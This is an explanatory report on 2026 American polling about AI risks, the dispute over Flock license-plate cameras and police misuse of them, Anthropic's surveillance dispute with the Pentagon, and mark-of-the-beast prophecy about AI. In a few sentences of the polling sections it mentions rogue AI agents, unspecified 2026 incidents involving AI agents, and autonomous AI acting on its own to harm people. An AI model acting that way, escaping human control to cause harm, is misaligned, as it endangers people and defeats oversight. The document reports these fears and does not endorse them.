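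Using AI seems to make little difference to people's fears about privacy. Among people who had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, 69% expected a negative impact on privacy, compared with 68% of those who had not used it at all. Views on education differed more between the two groups. Heavy users were more likely to expect good than harm (44% to 31%), while non-users were more likely to expect harm than good (49% to 14%).

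Other pollsters found much the same. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from February 17 to 23. When asked whether the increased use of AI would make people's personal information more secure, less secure or neither, 71% said less secure and only 3% said more secure. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped.

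None of these figures measures how many people fear AI surveillance, meaning the use of AI to identify, track or draw conclusions about people. The pollsters did not ask who would do the harm, so respondents worried about "privacy and data security" could have been thinking of a thief with stolen bank details, a company that trains its models on private messages, or a police camera.

Some people who expect AI to damage privacy evidently accept surveillance when the stated purpose is security. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, found 45% in favor of the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes and 44% against. The youngest adults, born from 1997 on, opposed it by 58% to 36%, while baby boomers supported it by 53% to 36%.

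### Growing concern, mostly for other people

General unease about AI rose in 2023 and then leveled off. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had reached a mass audience. The share was again 52% in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally.

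The overall share of people more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat, but among adults under 30 it rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. Worry about employment has also grown. Pew Research Center found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

People tend to expect these harms to fall on someone else. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap, with 40% expecting AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting a negative impact on themselves.

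Privacy seems to be an exception. Pew asked about respondents' own personal information, and 71% still expected it to become less secure. People who have received a data breach notice, or seen the same advertisement on one website after another, can imagine the harm from their own experience. That may help explain why the fear is equally common among people who use AI constantly and people who avoid it.

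### Extinction, misuse and AI acting on its own

Politico published a poll on September 16, 2026 about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. News outlets rounded the 63% total up to about two thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

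The answers are hard to turn into probabilities because the labels have no numbers. One person might call a 5% chance of extinction moderate, and another might call it enormous. "Almost certain" is less ambiguous. If the 17% of Americans who chose it meant it literally, they are close to Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%, which is extreme even among worried specialists. Some may have chosen it to express alarm rather than to make a forecast.

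About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity sincerely believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI again later that month, calling 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

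Quinnipiac then asked which of two dangers concerned people more. A majority, 52%, chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. In the experts' terms, most people were more concerned about misuse than about loss of control. The question did not cover accidents in which nobody intends harm and no agent is out of control, such as a hospital relying on a faulty AI diagnosis.

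People who consider misuse the greater danger may still worry about autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on September 18, 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

An earlier survey may help explain why misuse comes first. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online for the University of Wisconsin–Madison from October 7 to 16, 2025. They described generative AI as AI that creates new content such as text or images, and asked whether these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% at least somewhat agreed and 33% disagreed. People who believe AI can only follow instructions have good reason to worry about who gives them. The survey predates the 2026 incidents involving AI agents, which may have changed some minds.

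Political differences depend on the question. Eom and colleagues found almost none in 2025, when 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated AI's risk to society in the top two points of a five-point scale. Later questions about extinction produced larger gaps. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in its latest poll, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, so party loyalty could explain part of the difference.

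### Crossing boundaries

A person can object to AI without expecting it to kill anyone. Eom and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements about using AI in science and technology. Around 59% at least somewhat agreed that it will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed", and 64% that it will make it too hard to tell what is human and what is not.

This feeling is common, but many who share it feel it only mildly. The 59% who agreed include 26% of respondents who agreed only "somewhat" and 16% who agreed strongly. The statement also doesn't define the boundary, which could be a limit that God set, the line between a person and a machine, or a rule against copying an artist's work without permission. Only 40% agreed with a related statement, that AI will let people control nature in ways humans shouldn't.

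Far fewer people thought that making AI was wrong in itself. 27% agreed that it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, while 50% disagreed. Similarly, 29% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create it, and 46% disagreed. More people (36%) agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given the potential benefits. When asked whether creating AI is a matter of right and wrong at all, the largest group (37%) neither agreed nor disagreed.

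Religious accounts of AI could appeal to the 59%, because a preacher can say which boundary AI crosses and who set it. But the survey offers no evidence that these people already think in religious terms. Surveys of churchgoers and pastors address that question more directly.

### Regulation and distrust

Americans who worry about AI mostly want ordinary political remedies, such as regulation. In the second Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to say too little than too much, though the margin was smaller among Republicans. In September, 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

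*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that The Associated Press and the research organization NORC carried out from September 24 to 28. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the U.S. government, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. About as many said the same about protecting American workers.

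They have little faith in the people who would have to do this. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. According to Labow, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with AI, more than trusted either one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A voluntary agreement between the government and the companies, like the one President Trump announced on September 29, depends on two groups that most Americans distrust.

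### Experts and the public

The best direct comparison of experts with the public is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which Pew Research Center published in April 2025. Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, to 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences.

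The experts were far more hopeful than the public. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. The public was also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

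The public and the experts agreed on other subjects. About two thirds of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half worried that government regulation would not go far enough.

This gap is consistent with the warnings from AI researchers. Pew's experts included people who develop and apply AI for many purposes. Safety researchers, the most worried group in Field's survey, are a small minority of such people. Pew's main questions were also about benefits and harms over 20 years, and a person can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still see, say, a 5% chance of catastrophe.

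Pew's two 2026 surveys polled the public without a matching sample of experts. The share of the public more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between 2024 and 2026 (51% and 52%), while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points. The expert figures predate both the incidents of 2026 and the industry's calls for a slowdown, so the gap between experts and the public may have changed.

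### Other countries

The United States is among the most worried countries in international surveys. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The United States and Italy had the highest shares of people who were more concerned, at about 50%. South Korea had the lowest, at 16%, although it is also a rich country with wide access to AI.

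Trust in government to regulate AI also differs between countries. In the median country, 55% of people trusted their own country to do this effectively, compared with 44% in the United States and 89% in India.

A larger study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, also published in 2025, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Roughly three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies. People in poorer countries may see more to gain from AI where doctors and teachers are scarce, or they may have heard fewer stories about its failures. Either way, the American polls are a poor guide to what people elsewhere fear. Neither international study included questions specifically about the 2026 warnings.

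### Why the results differ

Different polls can seem to show that 73%, 63%, 27% or 17% of Americans fear that AI will destroy humanity. Much of this variation comes from the difference between thinking this is possible and thinking it is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument from May 29 to June 3, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

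Conditions and examples in a question also affect the answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought such AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect good safeguards could agree with that. Demand Progress, another advocacy group, asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, and named weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. "Yes" would be correct if even one such use were possible.

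| Poll | Fieldwork or publication | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico | September 13–15, 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate, 17% almost certain |
| Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
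| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025 | Significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards | Half said very likely |
| Demand Progress | September 6–11, 2025 | Whether people could use AI dangerously, with examples | 63% yes |

The answers a poll offers also affect how much support each remedy appears to have. When the Politico poll asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% said companies should slow down, while only 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A campaigner could cite the first poll as evidence that nearly half the country wants a halt, and an opponent could cite the second as evidence that most people don't.

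Unlike an open question, a prompted list also reminds people of risks they might never have mentioned, and it cannot record fears the pollster left out. Annenberg's 13 areas include household bills but not extinction, so the table cannot show whether people fear losing privacy more than extinction. In 2021, Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited to explain why in their own words. About a fifth wrote about lost jobs and about a sixth about surveillance, hacking or privacy, while fewer than one in ten wrote that AI might become too powerful. Those answers are too old to describe opinion now, but they suggest that far more people will say they fear powerful AI when asked about it than will bring it up themselves.

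People can worry about AI without making it a political priority. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off the list, and they made up a quarter of all voters. Jain takes this to mean that they don't care, but other explanations fit as well. A voter struggling with rent may rank the cost of living first, and one who sees no party with a credible plan for AI has little reason to vote on it. Some may have given the pollster an answer they had never thought through.

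Questions that ask about one issue at a time don't force such choices, so they make every issue look important. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important. Many people must hold both views, and the poll does not show which they would give up if the two conflicted.

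The September polls were also taken during unusually heavy news coverage of AI. Politico began polling the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and in the same month that Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Quinnipiac's release opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from September 18 to 21.

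Broader attitudes moved much less. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53% in September, a difference well within the margin of error. The large increase had come before March, from 44% in April 2025. Similarly, 63% told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64% told AP and NORC in late September that it was developing too fast.

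The September coverage may therefore have raised fear of extinction without much changing how people view AI in their own lives. The polls cannot confirm this, because the extinction questions asked before and after the warnings were worded differently, and Jain's poll covered only registered voters. An experiment that showed the warnings to only some people could separate the effect of the news from the effect of the question's wording.

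## License-plate cameras and the fear of AI surveillance

The dispute over Flock Safety's license plate readers is more specific than the privacy polls, which don't identify who would do the harm. Flock has installed more than 120,000 cameras across the United States since 2017, and they record about 20 billion plate scans a month. In 2026 the cameras became the subject of lawsuits, a Senate investigation and city council votes, largely because of how police had used the records.

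### From photograph to alert

A Flock Safety camera photographs each passing vehicle and sends the image to the company's servers. There, according to a company product sheet, machine-learning software reads the plate and identifies attributes such as the vehicle's color and make. The resulting record shows where and when a particular car passed. Flock kept each record for 30 days by default until August 2026, when it announced a cut to seven.

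An officer investigating a past crime can type in a plate number without a warrant and see where cameras have recorded it. A feature called "vehicle fingerprint" also lets officers search for vehicles by appearance, such as any white minivan with bumper stickers. Many agencies share their data, so one search can cover cameras in other cities and states.

Police can also put plates on a "hot list", and the software alerts them whenever a camera reads one. Some lists come from national databases of wanted vehicles and from alerts for abducted children, while agencies create others themselves. Alerts can also concern people whom nobody suspects of a crime. The sample alerts on Flock's product sheet include a stolen car, a known sex offender and a suspended student entering a campus.

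Flock's main camera model can read the plate of a speeding car at night or in heavy rain, according to a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Ordinary traffic cameras take similar pictures, but somebody has to look through them. Flock offered leases at around $3,000 per camera per year, so a small town can afford to log every car that uses its main road.

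AI can also search for patterns of behavior. In TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, says that Border Patrol uses AI to scan plate data for driving patterns and stops drivers whose driving the AI rates as suspicious. In such cases, police have no suspect until the software flags a driver.

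Flock Safety says in *How an automatic license plate recognition system works* that its plate data is not tied to names or addresses, that its plate readers have no facial recognition, and that customers control how they share data. However, police can look up a plate's registered owner, and repeated sightings can suggest where that person lives and works.

### Why many alerts can be wrong

Suppose a city's cameras make 1,000,000 reads a day, of which 100 are of wanted cars. The software raises an alert for 95 of those 100 and a false alert for 0.01% of the other 999,900 reads, or about 100.

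| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted cars | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other cars | 100 | 999,800 | 999,900 |
| Total | 195 | 999,805 | 1,000,000 |

About 100 of the 195 alerts (51%) are wrong, even though the software handles 99.99% of the other cars correctly. This happens because the base rate, the share of wanted cars among all the cars that pass, is low. If 1,000 of the reads were of wanted cars, the same software would raise 950 correct alerts and still about 100 false ones, so fewer than one alert in ten would be wrong. A company can truthfully advertise very high accuracy per read even when an officer who receives an alert has only about an even chance of finding a wanted car.

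The numbers in this example are invented, but the problem is real. The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, lists July 2026 news coverage of a California city where Flock cameras had the wrong plate 71% of the time. If that figure refers to alerts, the cameras could still be misreading the plates of very few of the cars they photograph.

Officers can catch many misreads by comparing the photograph with the listed plate before stopping anyone. This check doesn't help if the list is wrong, for example because nobody removed a stolen car after its owner got it back. Further sightings just repeat the mistake. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) describes how police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked Feder and his wife with Flock cameras for days before four officers wrongly stopped them.

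Even a correct alert shows only where a car was, not what its driver did. The ACLU cites the case of a Colorado officer who accused a woman of theft based on a Flock hit and refused to look at evidence that she was innocent.

### What police have searched for

The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 cases, investigators and prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, former partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases.

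A police chief in Georgia looked up the license plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. He texted her about her trips, sometimes within minutes, and she had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. She learned the extent of the searches from a website that collects police search logs. A judge had refused her a restraining order because she could not prove continuing abuse. The authorities eventually charged the chief with stalking, but he died before trial.

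Flock says officers who misuse the system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Fifty officers would be fewer than one in 2,000 users, but that count includes only officers whose misuse came to official attention. Many departments did little to check their officers' searches, and many search logs are not public.

Other disputed searches were official police business. The journalist Tom Sanders (2026) recounts in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that in May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital.

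Cities have also lost track of who could search their data. Pflugerville, Texas, had authorized 83 agencies to use its Flock system, but a public records request showed that more than 400 had used it. Search logs from Denver show more than 1,400 searches on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, since June 2024. California forbids its cities to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but several, including Santa Cruz, found that their data had gone to Flock's national network without officials' knowledge or intent (Michigan Public, 2026).

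Flock announced new safeguards about a week after the Post's report. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), officers must now label every search with a criminal case number, and software reviews all searches for abnormal activity. Both measures had been optional. Agencies can also limit sharing to certain kinds of investigation, for example by allowing searches about violent crime but not immigration. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the changes but thought the law should require such safeguards instead of leaving them to one company.

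Requiring a case number makes idle searches harder, but a dishonest officer could enter a false one. A Wisconsin officer accused of checking whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic had labeled his searches "welfare" checks, according to the criminal complaint. In some towns, the police chief supervises the system.

### The case for the cameras

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that misuse is inevitable with any police tool and that the company's logs help catch offenders. He calls the known abuses a trade-off he can make for the more than one million criminal investigations a year that Flock says it supports. Flock also says it helped find about 10,000 missing people in a year. WHRO (2026) reports that police in Norfolk, Virginia, credit the cameras with recovering stolen vehicles and lowering homicide rates.

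These figures do not show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the cameras. Flock's million includes any investigation in which an officer ran a search, even if a witness had already named the culprit. A fall in one city's homicide rate is also weak evidence, because homicide has fallen across the country in recent years, including in places without the cameras.

The evidence seems better for car theft. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders of plate readers cite research suggesting that they can reduce it. That is plausible, since plate readers can detect the stolen car itself. It does not follow that the cameras prevent murders or assaults to a similar degree. The recent cancellations may help answer this question, because researchers can now compare cities that removed their cameras with similar cities that kept them.

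### Whether a search needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. Courts therefore have to decide whether looking up a car's past movements is a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another, but it left open the question of "dragnet" methods. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for historical phone location records.

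Flock Safety's *Automated license plate readers and the Fourth Amendment* stresses that those phone records were much more detailed, with about 101 location points a day over 127 days. Federal judge Mark Davis followed similar reasoning in *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), a suit by two residents against Norfolk's camera program. In January he ruled for the city because its cameras did not capture all of a person's movements. He noted that almost all courts had reached the same result, but warned that plate readers "could become too intrusive" at some point. The residents have appealed.

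While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court limited the government's access to phone location data in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of such data to find a robbery suspect. The Court did not mention plate readers, but lawyers who oppose the cameras expect the decision to help them (Ludwig, 2026).

Two federal judges reached opposite conclusions, within about a month, on whether to admit evidence from Flock's license-plate cameras. In Oklahoma, a deputy had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. Judge Sara Hill threw out this evidence in October and called the network "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama refused to exclude similar evidence. He wrote that a camera provides only a snapshot of a car on a public road, and that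 a court may not speculate about Flock's future capabilities.

Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, far less than the phone records in *Carpenter* contained. But the number of sightings depends on the number of cameras, and a dense enough network could reconstruct most of a driver's day even if each camera still took the same kind of snapshot. That is why Davis left room for a different answer later. Tokson reads the recent decisions as a sign that warrantless use is unconstitutional, whereas Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) considers such challenges unlikely to succeed. Most decisions so far favor the police, but most of them came before *Chatrie*.

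### Cities that canceled and cities that stayed

Opponents have had more success with city councils than with judges. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and contracts that cities chose not to renew, so not all of these places broke a contract or gave up the cameras permanently. Flock says new city partnerships outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but it has not published the number of new customers.

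The opposition crosses party lines. On August 26, Democratic-leaning Tempe, Arizona, switched off its cameras, and nearby Republican-leaning Cave Creek did the same three hours later. That same day, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Flock, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised legislation against it. In *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, Gioino (2026) quotes Hawley's complaint that "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built."

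In December 2025, a divided San Diego council voted to keep the city's Flock license-plate cameras after hundreds of residents had spoken, most of them against, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the police signed a contract that month for another Flock product, Nova, without going through the city's public oversight process. The police said Nova was exempt. In August 2026, a man dressed as Darth Vader told the council that "the Emperor is a fan of Flock". In November, the council voted unanimously to shut the cameras off, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

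Canceling a contract can be slow. On September 22, three months after the police stopped Feder, Plymouth's council voted to end its contract with Flock. Flock's head office did not answer the city's letters, so the police chief had his staff unplug the cameras, which were still on their poles a month after the vote.

Other cities chose tighter rules. San Jose voted in March to keep its network but scale back parts of the program, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).

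### Harm without a malfunction

Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse, and its mayor agreed that the cameras had helped the police, but he still thought the risk of misuse was too great. Cave Creek objected mainly to the network's design, which let outside agencies search the town's data. Officials saw no way to guarantee residents' privacy once the data had left their control.

License-plate cameras can do harm even if they read every plate correctly and every officer follows the rules. They record the movements of people whom nobody suspects, and those people may change their behavior as a result. Someone who wants to visit a clinic or attend a protest may stay home because the trip would be recorded. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) makes a similar point about stalkers, whose victims "just have to believe that at any moment you could be" watching.

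Second, the purpose of the searches can change after a city installs the cameras. A city that buys them to find stolen cars may later learn that federal agents are using them for deportations. Residents may welcome or oppose that use, but they did not vote on it when they approved the contract.

Third, an accurate system can still serve unjust purposes. Better plate reading would reduce wrongful stops, but it would also make a list of political opponents more effective. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, recalls that police used private American databases, such as the Western Goals Foundation's, against progressive movements. He warns that plate readers make such lists easier to maintain, because Flock has advertised hot lists that private companies can share.

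Harms like these can count as systemic risks in the *International AI Safety Report*'s scheme. Limits on what data cities collect, how long they keep it and who can search it would help, but audits and better software would do little.

### Surveillance in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagreed over who sets such limits. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, the Pentagon asked AI companies in January for unrestricted access to their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, on the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

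Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that the company's contracts with the department had never included either use. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but argued that in a narrow set of cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline, and TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reports that he threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. A $200 million contract was also at stake.

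Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on X that the department had no interest in using AI for mass domestic surveillance, which he said was illegal, and that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On February 27, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to make the designation. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that months of negotiations had reached an impasse over the two exceptions, and it later sued.

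Anthropic described domestic surveillance as one of only two points in dispute. The statements do not show how much it mattered compared with autonomous weapons. They are also not evidence that the Pentagon had used Claude to monitor Americans, because Anthropic was refusing to permit a future use.

If mass surveillance is plainly illegal, as Parnell said, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's exception. But in the plate-reader cases, judges still disagree about whether police need a warrant to look up a month of a driver's movements, so a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes doesn't settle which surveillance is allowed.

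### From local cameras to repression

Many opponents of the cameras fear something larger than a corrupt police chief. Senator Sanders described Flock as part of a system that could tip the country into totalitarianism. The Washington Examiner's *Flock off* names the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson among the critics. Research on what surveillance does for governments that already repress their people partly supports this fear.

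In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. Purchases rose after unrest, and buying more of the technology reduced later unrest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists rose, and spending on public services fell. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents needs only to arrest a few people instead of keeping the whole population content.

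Popular accounts tend to describe a state that watches everybody all the time. In Xu's account, the state uses data about everybody to find a small number of opponents. This is closer to AI safety researchers' fear that automated surveillance could make a government permanent. Neither Chinese study shows that this is possible, and their findings do not transfer easily to the United States, where defendants can challenge the evidence and voters can press their councils to remove the cameras.

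Several fears about license-plate cameras describe existing practice. Police can look up an innocent person's movements without a warrant, officers have used the cameras to stalk people and make wrongful stops, and distant agencies have searched the data. The fear of organized political repression in the United States is an extrapolation from scattered cases. EFF found searches related to protests, and the ACLU reported that police in Kansas used plate readers to pursue a man who had written a critical opinion article, but these cases do not amount to a national program against dissent.

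Some claims go beyond the evidence. Flock's plate readers record a car only when it passes a camera, so they don't follow every driver continuously. There is also no sign of a hidden plan behind the network, and its growth can be explained without one. Venture capital firms paid for the expansion, and thousands of cities and police departments chose to buy the service. Each new customer that shared its data made the network more useful to the next.

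## The mark of the beast, from barcodes to AI

In Revelation 13, nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. This ban goes further than license plate records, which can show where people went but cannot stop them from buying groceries. For more than fifty years, American writers on prophecy have connected the ban with new payment and identification technologies. Recently they have added AI, usually as the system that would run the mark.

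### From a tattoo to AI

The most widely read modern version is in Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). The book sold over 28 million copies, according to *Hal Lindsey*, an entry in CDAMM, a dictionary of apocalyptic movements. Lindsey expected a world dictator whose ally, the False Prophet, would take control of the economy. People who swore allegiance to the dictator as God would receive "a tattoo or mark", and the rest would face death or be unable to trade or hold a job. He thought computers made this believable. Since people already had numbers from birth to death, it seemed "completely plausible" to him that a single number would soon serve for all their business, money and credit.

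*The Cultural Adaptation of Apocalyptic Imagery* (Stancil, 1999) compares the book with Lindsey's *Apocalypse Code* of 1997 and finds that a computer chip had replaced the tattoo. By then Lindsey also saw cash machine PINs as forerunners of a banking system through which one man could control everybody.

Barcodes attracted the same suspicion almost immediately. A supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned the first one in June 1974, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The History of the Bar Code*. Dera Ismail Khan Time's *The weird history of the barcode* (2024) reports that Jordan Frith, author of a book on barcodes, found a 1975 article in *Gospel Call* suggesting that they could be the mark. Mary Stewart Relfe developed the idea in *The New Money System* (1982), arguing that the code concealed the number 666. Richter (2020), in *It Wasn't the 'Mark of the Beast'*, recalls reading her book warily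 in the mid-1980s, because Lindsey's predictions had not come true, but finding that her arguments "actually made sense".

Her claim is based on a real resemblance. A scanner reads each digit as four stripes, alternately dark and light, and the widths for a six are 1-1-1-4. Every barcode also has thin "guard" lines at the beginning, middle and end. VirtualSalt, which tested the claim, gives the widths of the end guards as 1-1-1, so they look like a six without its wide stripe. The scanner uses the guards to find its place and does not read them as digits, so they don't spell 666. Even if they did, they would be the same on every product and could not identify a buyer. Relfe's books also reproduced license plates and bills containing 666, but the wiki article *Mary Stewart Relfe* points out that about one plate in 1,000 will have that number by chance.

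Radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips seemed to fit the text better, because a person can carry one under the skin of the hand. A reader sends a radio signal, and the chip returns an identification code. Shops use these chips to track stock, and vets put them in pets, as The Conversation's *What your pet's microchip has to do with the Mark* explains. The prophecy page *Mark of The Beast*, which has collected news about the chips since 2001, argues that control of all trade "obviously requires personal identification for all people".

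During the pandemic, some critics of COVID-19 vaccines said that immunization might be the mark, an idea that Christianity Today counts as part of Lindsey's legacy. The vaccine fit the prophecy poorly, since it was injected into the arm and carried no number. Proof of vaccination came closer, because New York City required it for indoor dining for some months in 2021 and 2022, though not for buying food in a shop.

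The most common candidates in 2026 are digital identity and digital currency. *The Trojan Horse for the Mark of the Beast Is Already Here* (Gillette, 2026) argues that the mark starts with digital ID, not with a mark. In Gillette's account, governments use the protection of children to make everyone accept digital ID, which ends anonymity and lets them watch every transaction, as they must before they can control transactions. The broadcaster Endtime Ministries published *Is a Central Bank Digital Currency the Mark of the Beast?* in June and *The Infrastructure of the Beast* (2026) in July.

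Writers and preachers have added AI to this list in more than one role. The blogger Whittaker, in *The Mark of the Beast*, writes of "AI-driven financial control" in a cashless society. The preacher Joseph Z, quoted by Universal Life Church, calls AI "the system that the beast will use to rule the world" and regards AI chips in the brain as another sign. Calvary Hanford's *Beast Blackmail*, a 2025 text from a California church, proposes that AI "fits the bill" for the speaking image in Revelation 13, which would find and kill people who refused to worship it.

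### The argument from feasibility

Although the technologies differ, the argument is nearly always the same:

1. Revelation 13 predicts that a future ruler will control all buying and selling.
2. A new technology makes such control feasible for the first time.
3. The technology is therefore the mark, or prepares the way for it.

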